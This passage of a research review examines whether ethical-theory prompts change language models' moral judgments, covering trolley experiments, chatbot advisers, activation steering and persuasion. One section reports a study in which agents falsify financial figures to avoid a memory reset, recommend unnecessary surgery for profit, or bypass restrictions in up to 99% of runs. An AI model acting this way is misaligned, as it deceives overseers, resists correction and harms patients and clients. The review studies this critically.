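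The answered dilemmas produced more agreement, but perhaps because of their subject matter rather than the ethical theory. In one of the six utilitarian dilemmas, a police chief considers torturing a kidnapping suspect, and a model that has supposedly approved of this might become more authoritarian for that reason alone. The deontological set includes a dilemma about a rescue program for refugees in the Mediterranean, which is itself a political issue. When the researchers replaced the utilitarian dilemmas with six statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, agreement was similar at 0.79, but the average shift changed to 1.05 on the economic axis and 4.01 on the social one. The shift therefore depended on the choice of material as well as the theory it represented.

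The researchers also recruited 100 people, sorted them by their answers to the dilemmas and compared groups of 30. People who mostly endorsed the utilitarian choices were 0.77 points further to the economic right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected them. The models' social shift of 1.95 was close to the human difference, but their economic shift of 2.35 was about three times as large. As with the conservative prompts in earlier experiments, the models may have exaggerated a real association.

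The utilitarian dilemmas had a larger effect when the prompt attributed the answers to somebody else. When asked to predict that person's politics from the same answers, the models shifted by 2.81 and 2.82 points. When asked to choose positions that would attract such a voter, they shifted by 3.50 and 4.60 points, with an agreement of 0.93. Models evidently associate utilitarian answers with certain politics and can use the association strategically, even when the prompt doesn't assign them the view. A shift under a first-person prompt may rely on the same knowledge, so it is weaker evidence that the prompt gave the model a value.

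### Trolley problems under ten framings

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested all three theories on 14 models from six companies, using the same 27 variations on the trolley problem from an online game called Absurd Trolley Problems. Some are close to the philosophers' versions, while in others pulling the lever costs the player their life savings or destroys the Mona Lisa. The game's players have cast more than 100 million votes, which show what people chose.

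The system prompt told the model that it was "an ethics expert", had to answer "without evasion" and should explain its choice. Nine of the ten conditions added that a particular moral outlook guided the expert, while the default condition did not. With one answer for each combination, the experiment produced 3,780 decisions, or 378 per condition.

| Framing | Lever pulled | Difference from default |
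|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | +16 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | +14 |
| Altruism | 76% | +10 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | +1 |
| Default | 66% | 0 |
| Deontology | 63% | -3 |
| Egoism | 61% | -5 |
| Safety first | 44% | -22 |
| Obeying the law | 37% | -29 |
| Loyalty to family | 31% | -35 |

If the answers were independent, a difference of about seven points would be statistically significant at the 95% level. The differences for the utilitarian, virtue-ethics and altruistic framings are larger than that, as are those for the three framings at the bottom of the table, but the difference for the deontological framing is not. This calculation is rough because answers to the same problem tend to be similar, but it suggests that a deontological instruction had little effect on the overall rate.

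A deontologist might not object to that result. Many deontologists think it is permissible to divert a trolley away from five people even if it kills one, because the death is a side effect and not the means of saving the others. The footbridge version separates the theories more clearly. The models' default answers may also have already been close to the ones they give under a deontological instruction.

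The two-point difference between utilitarianism and virtue ethics is well within chance. Utilitarians and virtue ethicists can agree on what to do, so this doesn't prove that the models misunderstood either theory. But you couldn't tell from the pulling rates alone which of the two instructions a model had received. The experiment also didn't include a prompt that simply tells the model to do what is right, which might have raised the rate just as much.

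Pulling the lever doesn't always mean the same thing, either. In one problem, it saves a rich man at the cost of a million-dollar bribe, and in another it saves a best friend by killing a stranger. Averaging over such different choices hides most of what the theories disagree about. The individual problems are more informative:

- When the choice was between five lobsters and one cat, 41% of the default answers saved the lobsters, compared with 29% under utilitarianism and 81% under fairness. A utilitarian can defend either choice, depending on how much a cat and a lobster can suffer.
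- When the models could save five people by sacrificing themselves, all did so under both the default and the utilitarian framing, leaving a utilitarian prompt nothing to change. The rate fell to 69% under deontology and 29% under the instruction to obey the law.
- When the choice was between a best friend and five strangers, 81% saved the friend under family loyalty, 13% under fairness and almost none under deontology.

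The last example is the most convincing because fairness and loyalty to family have opposite implications for saving a friend, and the answers moved accordingly. But "loyalty" favors the friend almost by definition, so a model could give that answer without reasoning from a theory.

These percentages are approximate. One answer from each of 14 models could not produce a share of exactly 41% or 81%, so at least some problems must have had a different number of answers. Ding and colleagues also report conflicting figures for bribery. In one place they say that no model paid the bribe except under egoism and family loyalty, but in another they say that 41% did under utilitarianism.

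Ding and colleagues publish only averages for each framing, so it is unclear how consistent the effects were across models. The 16-point rise under utilitarianism amounts to about 60 extra decisions to pull the lever. Every model could have changed its answer to about four of the 27 problems, or five models could have changed 12 answers each while the others changed none. Huang and colleagues' three models responded very differently to the questionnaire, so the second possibility is plausible.

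Under the deontological framing, 14% of explanations contradicted the model's own choice, compared with 5% under the utilitarian framing. This raises further doubt about the deontological framing.

### Two moral advisers built from GPT-4o

Sustaining a moral position through a conversation is harder for a model than giving a yes or no answer to a trolley problem. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that GPT-4o could do it. The researchers built one version of the model around deontological principles and another around utilitarian ones, then let people discuss moral dilemmas with them.

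Both versions ran through OpenAI's API at a temperature of 1. A separate validation study confirmed that their answers reliably reflected the intended principles. Lyu and colleagues describe in a supplement how they built and validated both versions. They don't specify in the main paper whether the principles were in a system prompt, so the result may not carry over to a two-sentence instruction.

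To measure the effect on people, they used process dissociation, a method that separates two reasons for accepting or rejecting harm. It uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act leads to the best outcome and ten similar ones in which it doesn't. Someone who cares only about outcomes accepts harm in the first group and rejects it in the second, while someone who objects to harm as such rejects it in both.

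Let $U$ be the probability that a person responds to the outcome and $D$ the probability that, when they don't, they reject the harm anyway. The chances that they reject the act are then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm doesn't pay}) = U + (1-U)D,$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm pays}) = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$. A person who rejects nine of the ten acts when harm doesn't produce the better outcome, and six of ten when it does, has a $U$ of 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3 and a $D$ of 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. For someone who always chooses the better outcome, $U$ is 1 and $D$ can't be calculated, which is why Lyu and colleagues excluded a few participants.

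The first experiment had 124 participants, who began by judging the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged them all without help. The table shows the average scores, standardized to center on about zero.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
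| Deontological | deontological | -0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | utilitarian | -0.18 | -0.34 | -0.33 |
| Utilitarian | deontological | -0.25 | -0.30 | -0.15 |
| Utilitarian | utilitarian | -0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the matching inclination by more than 0.8 points and had no significant effect on the other. After two weeks, about 72% of the deontological gain and 81% of the utilitarian gain remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times, so some may have remembered what they had decided with the chatbot.

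In a second experiment with 274 Americans, a control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The utilitarian version again raised only the utilitarian inclination. This time the deontological version also lowered the utilitarian inclination, to -0.59 compared with 0.01 in the control group.

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal abortion, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, none of which the chatbots had been set up to discuss. A statistical analysis linked the increase in deontological inclination to less willingness to vote for each one. For abortion, the estimated effect on agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be. These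 results estimate how much the chatbots affected the ratings by changing the measured inclination, not the overall differences between the groups. They could be wrong if something else affected both the inclination and the policy ratings.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two versions of GPT-4o and ended up with different views, so the versions must have argued differently on average. The principles therefore affected more than survey ratings. The researchers had prepared both versions to discuss dilemmas, and the result does not show what they would have done in other tasks.

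Process dissociation could also improve tests on the models themselves. Suppose a model at baseline rejects 90% of harmful acts that don't improve the overall outcome and 60% of those that do, and that a utilitarian prompt lowers the second rate to 20%. If the first rate stays at 90%, $U$ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, as it should under a utilitarian prompt. If the first rate falls to 50%, $U$ is still 0.3, and only $D$ has fallen, from 0.86 to 0.29. In that case, the model has become more tolerant of harm, even pointless harm, but no more concerned with outcomes. How often a model pulls a lever can't distinguish these cases.

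### An agent with a theory in its prompt

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents take harmful actions to complete a task or avoid being shut down, and whether an ethical theory in the system prompt changes how often they do so.

They wrote 16 scenarios in programming, health care, cybersecurity and finance. In one, a patient has mild knee arthritis, and medical guidelines recommend physical therapy, but the clinic earns more from surgery. In another, an agent managing an investment fund must either report a large loss, which will trigger a memory reset, or falsify the figures. In each scenario, the agent has three tools for proper conduct and three for misconduct, and one tool in each group ends the scenario. Another model,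 Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the consequences of each step. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that end with the misconduct tool.

To test the theories, Wang and colleagues ran two experiments in which they added one of three instructions to the prompt of a single model, Qwen3-235B. When the agent chose a harmful tool in the main experiment, the simulated system issued strong warnings but let it proceed. In a preliminary experiment, the system refused to carry out the harmful actions.

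| Instruction | Harmful tools work after a warning | Harmful tools blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No theory | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Deontological | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue ethics | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The utilitarian instruction raised the rate by 28.4 points in the main experiment and lowered it by 22.9 points in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent weighing costs and benefits will comply when the system resists strongly and find reasons to break rules when it doesn't. This is plausible, as a utilitarian's choices should depend on circumstances. But an act utilitarian counts the harm to everyone, and it is hard to see how unnecessary knee surgery or a concealed data breach could be best for everyone in nearly 99% of runs.

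The wording of the instruction may explain this more directly. The agent was told to pursue the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement". Its main goal, stated elsewhere in the same prompt, was to serve a particular company or client unconditionally, getting around restrictions if necessary. Together, the two passages nearly permit the agent to break the rules for that company or client. A utilitarian prompt stating that patients and the public count equally might have had the opposite effect.

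The other two instructions are just as far from standard versions of their theories. The virtue-ethics instruction lists "loyalty, reliability, and obedience" as the core virtues and leaves out honesty, justice and compassion. It also tells the agent to respond to the needs of whomever it serves. The deontological instruction requires strict compliance with established rules, so it describes a follower of social norms better than it describes a Kantian.

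That instruction was also the clearest of the three, since it ruled out any departure from procedure, whatever the outcome. Yet 65.6% of runs in the main experiment ended with the agent using the harmful tool, only 4.7 points fewer than with no theory. With 400 runs per condition, a gap that small could be due to chance. Another instruction in the same system prompt can evidently outweigh an ethical framing prompt. When Wang and colleagues left out the theories and only softened the statement of the agent's goal, the rate fell to 44.2%, a much larger drop than the deontological instruction produced.

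The reversal between the two experiments may not be entirely due to the blocked tools. In the preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried the warning-only setting with no theory and got 90.8%, which should have matched the 70.3% in the main experiment. Their general comparison of ten models gives 86.4% for Qwen3-235B with apparently the same settings. So the rate differed by as much as 20 points under supposedly identical settings, almost as much as the effects attributed to utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Measured against 90.8%, the utilitarian instruction would have raised the rate by only 7.9 points.

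Other models might respond quite differently, since their rates of choosing the harmful tool without any theory in the prompt ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. A utilitarian prompt can't raise the rate much for a model that already does so in almost every run.

Adding the questionnaire to this experiment might not show whether the model had acquired a value. The virtue-ethics instruction would probably raise the Loyalty and Authority scores because it praises loyalty and obedience. That would agree with the main experiment, in which the agent served its principal more often, but the same few words could have produced both results. A better test would use an instruction that names neither trait and a scenario in which a virtuous person would have to disobey.

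## What does an ethical instruction change inside the model?

Telling three small open models to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian strongly changed the reasons they gave. But where researchers measured the models' internal states, only a small part of the change depended on which theory the instruction named. The models judged dilemmas and did not fill in the questionnaire, so the results are evidence about how ethical framing prompts work, but only indirect evidence about foundation scores.

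### How activation steering works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that the next layer takes as input. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last token's final state.

In activation steering, researchers alter these states while the model writes. To build and use a steering vector for utilitarianism, they can:

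1. Give the model a situation with a neutral instruction, such as to make a decision and explain it, and record the last token's state at one layer.
2. Give it the same situation with an instruction to apply utilitarianism, and record the state at the same place.
3. Subtract the neutral state from the utilitarian one, and average the differences over many situations. The average is the steering vector.
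4. Give the model a new situation with only the neutral instruction, and add a multiple of the vector to the state at that layer for every token it writes.

If the vector captures what the instruction changed, the model should now reason like a utilitarian without having received the instruction.

The utilitarian instruction differs from the neutral one both in asking the model to apply an ethical theory and in specifying which one. Suppose the model's internal state had only two numbers and was (2, 1) under the neutral instruction, (6, 2) under a Kantian one and (6, 0) under a utilitarian one. Subtracting the neutral state would give a Kantian vector of (4, 1) and a utilitarian vector of (4, -1). Both vectors mostly add 4 to the first number, and they differ only in the second. A researcher who tested only the utilitarian vector might see more moral reasoning in the answers and wrongly conclude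 that the vector controls utilitarianism.

### Kantian and utilitarian reasons

To catch this mistake, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used what they call the competing-target test, which compares each theory's vector with one built the same way for the rival theory. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, using moral dilemmas from two public collections. They built the vectors from 64 situations and tested them on eight others, then repeated the main comparison on 24 more.

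Some instructions only named Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, while others also defined the theory. They resemble ethical framing prompts, except that they called for a decision with reasons.

Another model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored every answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. Naming a theory earned no points by itself.

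Selectivity is the gain on the requested theory minus the gain on its rival. Write $Y_t$ for the score on the requested theory, $Y_r$ for the score on the rival, $q$ for the instruction or vector, and $\varnothing$ for the neutral instruction with no vector. Then

$$\text{Sel}(q) = [Y_t(q) - Y_t(\varnothing)] - [Y_r(q) - Y_r(\varnothing)].$$

In one of the dilemmas, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Under the neutral instruction, OLMo chose the policy and scored 0.83 for both theories. Its reasons included honesty and due process as well as possible harm to an innocent student. When the instruction named Kantian deontology, the model made the same choice, but its Kantian score rose to 1.00 and its utilitarian score fell to 0. The selectivity is

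$$(1.00 - 0.83) - (0 - 0.83) = 1.00.$$

The Kantian vector and the utilitarian vector both left the two scores at 0.83, so their selectivity was 0.

In this example, the instruction mostly removed utilitarian reasons, because the neutral answer already contained plenty of Kantian ones. A utilitarian prompt could likewise change the questionnaire results mainly by lowering ratings.

The next table gives the average selectivity on the first eight test situations. Averaged over the two theories, it can't exceed 1.

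| Model | Theory named | Theory named and defined | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Adding a definition made little difference, so the name alone was enough to elicit the right kind of reasons. In the experiment on political positions, however, the name alone moved models in different directions. Giving a utilitarian reason for a decision probably takes less inference than answering questions about taxes or patriotism.

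The table shows results for vectors applied at the stronger of two strengths. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a difference of less than 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric, would be too small to be useful. They calculated the vectors in three ways and applied each at both strengths, and all six combinations produced differences below that margin in every model. Across all 32 test situations, the average difference for the main type of vector was between 0.001 and 0.021.

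At the stronger setting, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors led to the same answer, word for word, in 5% of cases for Llama, 8% for OLMo and 31% for Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, both vectors had changed the unsteered answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of the matching answers were the same as the unsteered one, which suggests that the vectors were often too weak to change the answer.

The scores are less certain than they look in the table. Xu and Sun had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the answers, and its scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.22 to 0.34 for Kantian ethics and 0.43 to 0.68 for utilitarianism. No human checked either model's scores. But in Claude's scores, too, the instructions separated the theories and the vectors did not, and any consistent judge must give identical answers identical scores.

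### A request to apply some theory

The two vectors can be split exactly into a part they share and a part that separates them. If $v_K$ is the Kantian vector and $v_U$ the utilitarian one, then

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d,$$

where $s = (v_K + v_U)/2$ is the shared part and $d = (v_K - v_U)/2$ is the specific part. In the example with two numbers, $s$ is (4, 0) and $d$ is (0, 1). The squared length of each vector is $4^2 + 1^2 = 17$, so the specific part carries 1/17 of it, or about 6%.

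The real vectors are much the same. Their cosines, which measure how closely they point in the same direction (1 means exactly the same), were 0.90 for Llama and Qwen and 0.85 for OLMo. When two vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, the specific part makes up $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length, or 5% to 8% here.

To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded the models' states under several other instructions. One asked for an ethical theory without naming any, and another added non-moral text about as long as the definitions. The direction of the shared part matched that of the request for an unnamed theory much more closely than that of the non-moral text, so the shared part isn't just a response to a longer prompt.

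Virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people produced the same dominant component. A virtue-ethics prompt therefore probably also acts largely as a request to apply some theory, although Xu and Sun only compared internal states for virtue ethics and didn't score any answers. The component may not be specific to ethics, because it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective.

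When Xu and Sun added the shared part alone, answers moved towards Kantian reasons by a seventh to a third of the effect of the instructions. A random vector of the same length moved them the same way by about a tenth, because it damaged utilitarian reasoning more than Kantian reasoning. The shared part's effect was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo. Still, a general instruction to be ethical may push some models slightly towards deontology, which is another reason to include one as a control when testing a deontological prompt.

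### Stronger and more exact edits

The specific part could still matter despite its small share of the squared length. It is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and a small change in one direction could have a large effect on a model. Xu and Sun therefore isolated this part and tried several stronger or more exact edits.

| Edit | Share of the instructions' selectivity recovered |
|---|---|
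| Specific part alone, at its original length | about a tenth, the same as a random vector |
| Specific part alone, made longer while answers stayed coherent and accurate | a quarter to four tenths |
| Difference between states recorded for the same test situation | about a tenth |
| State of the last prompt token replaced at every layer | at most a tenth |

Making the specific part eight times longer recovered almost half in Llama and Qwen, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most an eighth. That direction therefore has some control over the choice of theory. But at eight times the length, the quality of the answers fell too far, and OLMo wrote until it reached the length limit. The edit that used the test situation's own states did no better than the average vector, so coming from other dilemmas doesn't fully explain why the vectors failed.

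Activation steering worked better for tone, so the failure of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors isn't a general failure of the method. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have much less in common with each other than the two ethical vectors do, each moved answers towards their own tone. At twice their original length, they recovered a quarter to four tenths of the effect of tone instructions. At the same relative strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors recovered at most about a sixth of the effect of ethical instructions, and both moved answers in the same direction.

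The best clue to how the instruction works comes from an experiment by Xu and Sun. They gave the model the neutral prompt but replaced the last prompt token's state at every layer with its state under the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The probabilities for the first token of the answer necessarily matched those under the real instruction, because the model computes them from that state. But the rest of the answer hardly differed between the two replacements, which often produced identical text.

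This happens because language models use attention, a mechanism that lets each new token draw on the states of all earlier tokens, including those of the instruction. A model with "Kantian" in its prompt can use that word at every step of its explanation. If only the last state is replaced, the model soon has to continue from a neutral prompt. Xu and Sun conclude that the instruction influences the model from its own position in the text.

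The model may therefore keep using an ethical framing prompt as a standing instruction, rather than entering a utilitarian state that persists on its own.

But questionnaire ratings may work differently from written reasons. If the model answers with a single digit, its final state before the digit determines the probability of every rating, so any effect a utilitarian prompt has on the rating must have reached that state. The replacement that failed on long explanations would therefore reproduce a one-digit rating exactly. Researchers would need to record the states at that point under both theories to see whether the specific part is also small for questionnaire items.

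### Why a failed edit doesn't settle the matter

The vectors' failure shows that adding these particular vectors in these places isn't enough to make a model reason from one theory. The model could still represent the theories separately, for instance in patterns that span many tokens or don't correspond to a single direction. Xu and Sun also tried two other layers and found one combination in Llama that reached their margin. Its effect was about a tenth as large as that of the instructions, and the surrounding layers showed nothing similar. The researchers did not test edits learned through training, or changes to the model's weights such as fine-tuning on written ethical principles.

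Some evidence suggests that models contain theory-specific information. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take internal states as input, for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Deontology probes worked partly on virtue scenarios, but commonsense probes failed badly on justice scenarios. If the models represented only whether an act is acceptable, a probe trained on one category should work reasonably well on the others.

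But Xu and colleagues also found that the probes relied partly on surface features of the test questions. A probe might detect the phrasing of deontology questions rather than deontological reasoning. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model, which might not use it when writing its reasons.

### Controlling which theory a model names

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much stronger internal control. They tested Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi 1.5 6B, which are all older than the models in the competing-target test, on 495 everyday moral conflicts from Reddit. Each model had to say whether the narrator's behavior was acceptable and then give a one-sentence reason that began "From a" and named either deontology or utilitarianism.

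Yuan and colleagues looked for places where processing related to the two theories first overlaps and then separates. They probed attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, to find those whose states helped predict judgments under both theories. In the next part of the layer, they identified units associated with only one theory. They blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units for the unwanted theory and left the rest of the layer alone.

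The table shows the average probability of naming utilitarianism instead of deontology.

| Model | No edit | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Llama and Yi moved as intended in both directions. Vicuna didn't, because blocking deontology made it name utilitarianism less often, by 20 points. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response, but the change was in the wrong direction.

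For finer control, they then found one direction associated with utilitarian answers and one with deontological answers in each relevant layer, and adjusted the model's state between them to match a requested percentage. They compared this with a prompt that gave each theory a percentage weight. The next table shows the average probability of naming utilitarianism for each requested weight.

| Weight on utilitarianism | Llama 2, prompt | Llama 2, internal edit | Vicuna, prompt | Vicuna, internal edit |
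|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% | 100% | 94% |
| 60% | 76% | 62% | 99% | 57% |
| 40% | 10% | 41% | 75% | 42% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% | 23% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

At weights of 0% and 100%, which are closest to ordinary ethical framing prompts, the prompt worked at least as well as the internal edit. The internal edit was better at producing a mixture, but the comparison is unfair to the prompt, which told the model to decide close cases in favor of the theory with the higher weight. A model that followed that instruction with an 80% weight on utilitarianism might reasonably name utilitarianism almost every time.

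An edit that controls which ethical theory a model names may not control its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues chose which units to block by how closely each aligned with the model's internal direction for words such as "utilitarianism", then measured the probability of those same words. The edit could have made a word more likely without first changing how the model processed the conflict. Once the model has written that it is taking a utilitarian perspective, it will tend to continue with a utilitarian reason, just as it would after a utilitarian prompt.

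Human annotators checked 100 sentences per model and judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81% for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. The models therefore usually did more than name a theory, but about one reason in six didn't fit.

A test without the names provides better evidence. Yuan and colleagues asked Llama 2 to choose between never violating rights and maximizing welfare even if that sometimes violates them. As they changed the requested weight on utilitarianism from 0% to 40%, 60% and 100%, the share of answers that chose welfare rose from 0% to 35%, 60% and 100%. This is the closest they come to a survey item, but it is only one question, and they asked it 495 times with the two options always in the same order.

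### Do the two steering studies conflict?

One study found almost no separate control over the theories and the other found nearly complete control, but they measured different outcomes. Yuan and colleagues' percentages for the two theories always sum to 100, so an edit that strengthened both kinds of reasoning equally would appear to do nothing. An edit that only made the model favor one theory's name would appear to succeed. Xu and Sun scored the two kinds of reasons separately and gave no credit for naming a theory.

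The two studies also edited the model differently. Yuan and colleagues intervened in many layers at once and used directions that contrast one theory with the other. Xu and Sun's main vectors contrast a theory with a neutral instruction, so they keep what the two theories share. Xu and Sun also tried a direction between the two theories at one layer. At its original length, it recovered about a tenth of the instructions' effect, but they didn't test the blocking method.

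Some of Yuan and colleagues' own comparisons agree with the more skeptical result. When they took directions from prompts that named a theory and applied them at all the relevant layers, Llama 2 still named utilitarianism with an average probability of 50% at a requested weight of 0%. Directions taken from ethical prompts are therefore unreliable, but they are not always useless, since applying prompt-based directions at a single well-chosen layer gave probabilities of 15% at a weight of 0% and 84% at 100%.

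Researchers could settle the disagreement by scoring the answers from the blocking experiment for both Kantian and utilitarian reasons, ideally after removing the opening words that name the theory. If the two kinds of reasons still separated, Yuan and colleagues would have found the specific control that the simpler vectors lacked.

### Steering answers to the revised questionnaire

Unlike these two studies, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured moral foundations. It used the MFQ-2, the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers six foundations with items rated from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues averaged two of the foundations, equality and proportionality, into a single Fairness score.

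The researchers derived a vector for each foundation from about 200 one-sentence descriptions of moral violations, not from ethical instructions. They recorded the model's internal states for these descriptions and subtracted the average state for other foundations or for breaches of social norms. The experiment tests whether states related to a concern such as loyalty affect survey answers, but not whether a utilitarian prompt changes those states.

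They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models that had only learned to predict text and half versions trained to follow instructions. They added each vector while the model answered the MFQ-2 and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the five options. To compare models, they measured the strength $\rho$ of each vector as a fraction of the typical length of a state at that layer, from -0.2 to 0.2. The change in the foundation score was approximately

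$$\Delta F = k\rho,$$

where a larger $k$ means that the model's answers are easier to steer.

For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, $k$ was 1.42, so a vector at the maximum strength of 0.2 raised the score by about 0.28 points on the 1-to-5 scale, or 0.36 points when rescaled to 0 to 5. For the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, $k$ was 2.62, which gives 0.66 points on the 0-to-5 scale. These changes are moderate, and smaller than the drop in Care predicted for a typical model that began to answer as an act utilitarian.

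The response was close to linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. But for each combination, Yu and colleagues chose the layer where the vector raised the matching MFQ-2 score most, among those with a nearly linear response, and then reported results from the same questionnaire. With dozens of layers to choose from, this makes success more likely. Using half of the items to choose the layer and the other half to test it would give a fairer estimate.

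They did use the chosen layers on a different values survey and a question about political views. There, the vectors for the binding foundations shifted answers in the conservative direction, as research on people would predict. The choice of layers is less likely to explain this result, because they selected the layers without using that survey or question.

In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, adding a Care vector changed the Care score almost six times as much as adding an Authority vector of the same length changed the Authority score. Persona prompts tended to have the opposite effect in the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, moving the binding foundations more than Care and Fairness. The models and methods differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that a prompt works simply by adding something like these vectors.

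Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent the foundations as distinct directions, but the separation is small for some foundations. They applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In a typical base model, a post about Authority scored higher than a non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a post about Loyalty did so 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The directions for Loyalty and Authority were also nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models.

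A Loyalty vector could therefore raise the Loyalty score by changing how the model responds to authority. The main results cover only each vector's effect on its own foundation, but in the Norwegian steering experiment a loyalty vector raised Authority more than Loyalty. The competing-target test would also help here. If an Authority vector raised the Loyalty score as much as the Loyalty vector did, neither would give separate control.

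Combining the methods would test an ethical framing prompt more directly. Let $h(s)$ be the model's state just before it rates an item under prompt $s$, $h(\varnothing)$ its state at baseline, and $v_f$ the vector for foundation $f$, scaled to a length of 1. The prompt's movement along that vector is

$$m_f(s) = v_f \cdot [h(s) - h(\varnothing)].$$

An act utilitarian prompt should produce negative movement for Loyalty and Purity, and the wordings that produce the largest movements should also lower the Loyalty and Purity scores most. The experiment would need Kantian prompts as a control, because asking a model to apply any ethical theory might produce much of the same movement. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

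## Does an assigned ethical view last under pressure, and does training make it last longer?

Nobody appears to have assigned a model an ethical theory, argued against that theory and then given the model the questionnaire again. In related experiments, a few turns of argument changed many of the models' moral choices, and personas assigned by a prompt faded over long conversations. Training on a theory can change a model's answers even when no prompt mentions the theory, but it is unclear whether a trained view withstands argument better than a prompted one.

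### Arguing models out of their choices

For their 2024 persuasion experiment, Huang and colleagues used 100 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, a public collection of moral scenarios that each offer two actions. A model first answered each scenario repeatedly so the researchers could estimate how likely it was to choose each action. They then told the model which action it had chosen and had it discuss the scenario with a second model, which they had instructed to act as a professional persuader and argue for the other action. Afterwards, the first model answered the scenario again with the whole conversation in its prompt.

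The researchers tried conversations of 2 to 10 turns and settled on four, because longer ones changed only slightly more decisions. Of the eight models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were the easiest to persuade and changed their decisions in almost half the scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were harder to persuade. The outcome depended much more on the model defending its choice than on the persuader. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the individual rates are mainly of historical interest.

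Huang and colleagues also calculated the change in action likelihood, which is the absolute difference in an action's probability before and after the conversation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the persuader, the change averaged 0.49 for Claude 3 Haiku on the ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 on scenarios with a clear answer.

Arguments of equal force could produce both figures, so the figures don't show that Claude gave the arguments less weight when the answer was clear. Suppose an argument divides the odds of the original choice by nine. If the odds start at 3 to 1, they fall to 1 to 3, and the probability of that choice drops from 0.75 to 0.25. If they start at 99 to 1, they fall to 11 to 1, and the probability drops only from 0.99 to 0.92. The model would usually reverse its decision in the first case and almost never in the second.

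### Steady scores and changeable choices

Claude 3 Haiku's questionnaire scores barely moved under the ethical framing prompts, but arguments easily changed its choices. GPT-4o's scores shifted a lot under the utilitarian prompt, but it resisted persuasion better than Haiku did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can be stable on one test and not on the other.

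The two experiments put different kinds of pressure on a model. An ethical framing prompt states only a general principle, while the persuader discussed the specific scenario and could respond to what the model had just written. The experiments also ask for different kinds of answers. A model can rate cruelty as extremely relevant every time and still have no settled view on whether to break a promise to spare someone distress.

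The persuaded models had no assigned theory to defend, either. Their instructions attributed a choice to them and told them to take part in the conversation, but gave them no reason to keep that choice. A model told to be a utilitarian might have been harder to persuade because it had a principle to appeal to, or easier if the persuader argued from consequences.

Mistral 7B was the only model whose decisions didn't change more as the conversations got longer. The transcripts suggest that the two sides had strayed from their roles, so a small model can lose track of the task before an argument changes its answer. A test of whether a utilitarian prompt lasts would need to distinguish confusion from persuasion, because either might make a model stop answering as a utilitarian.

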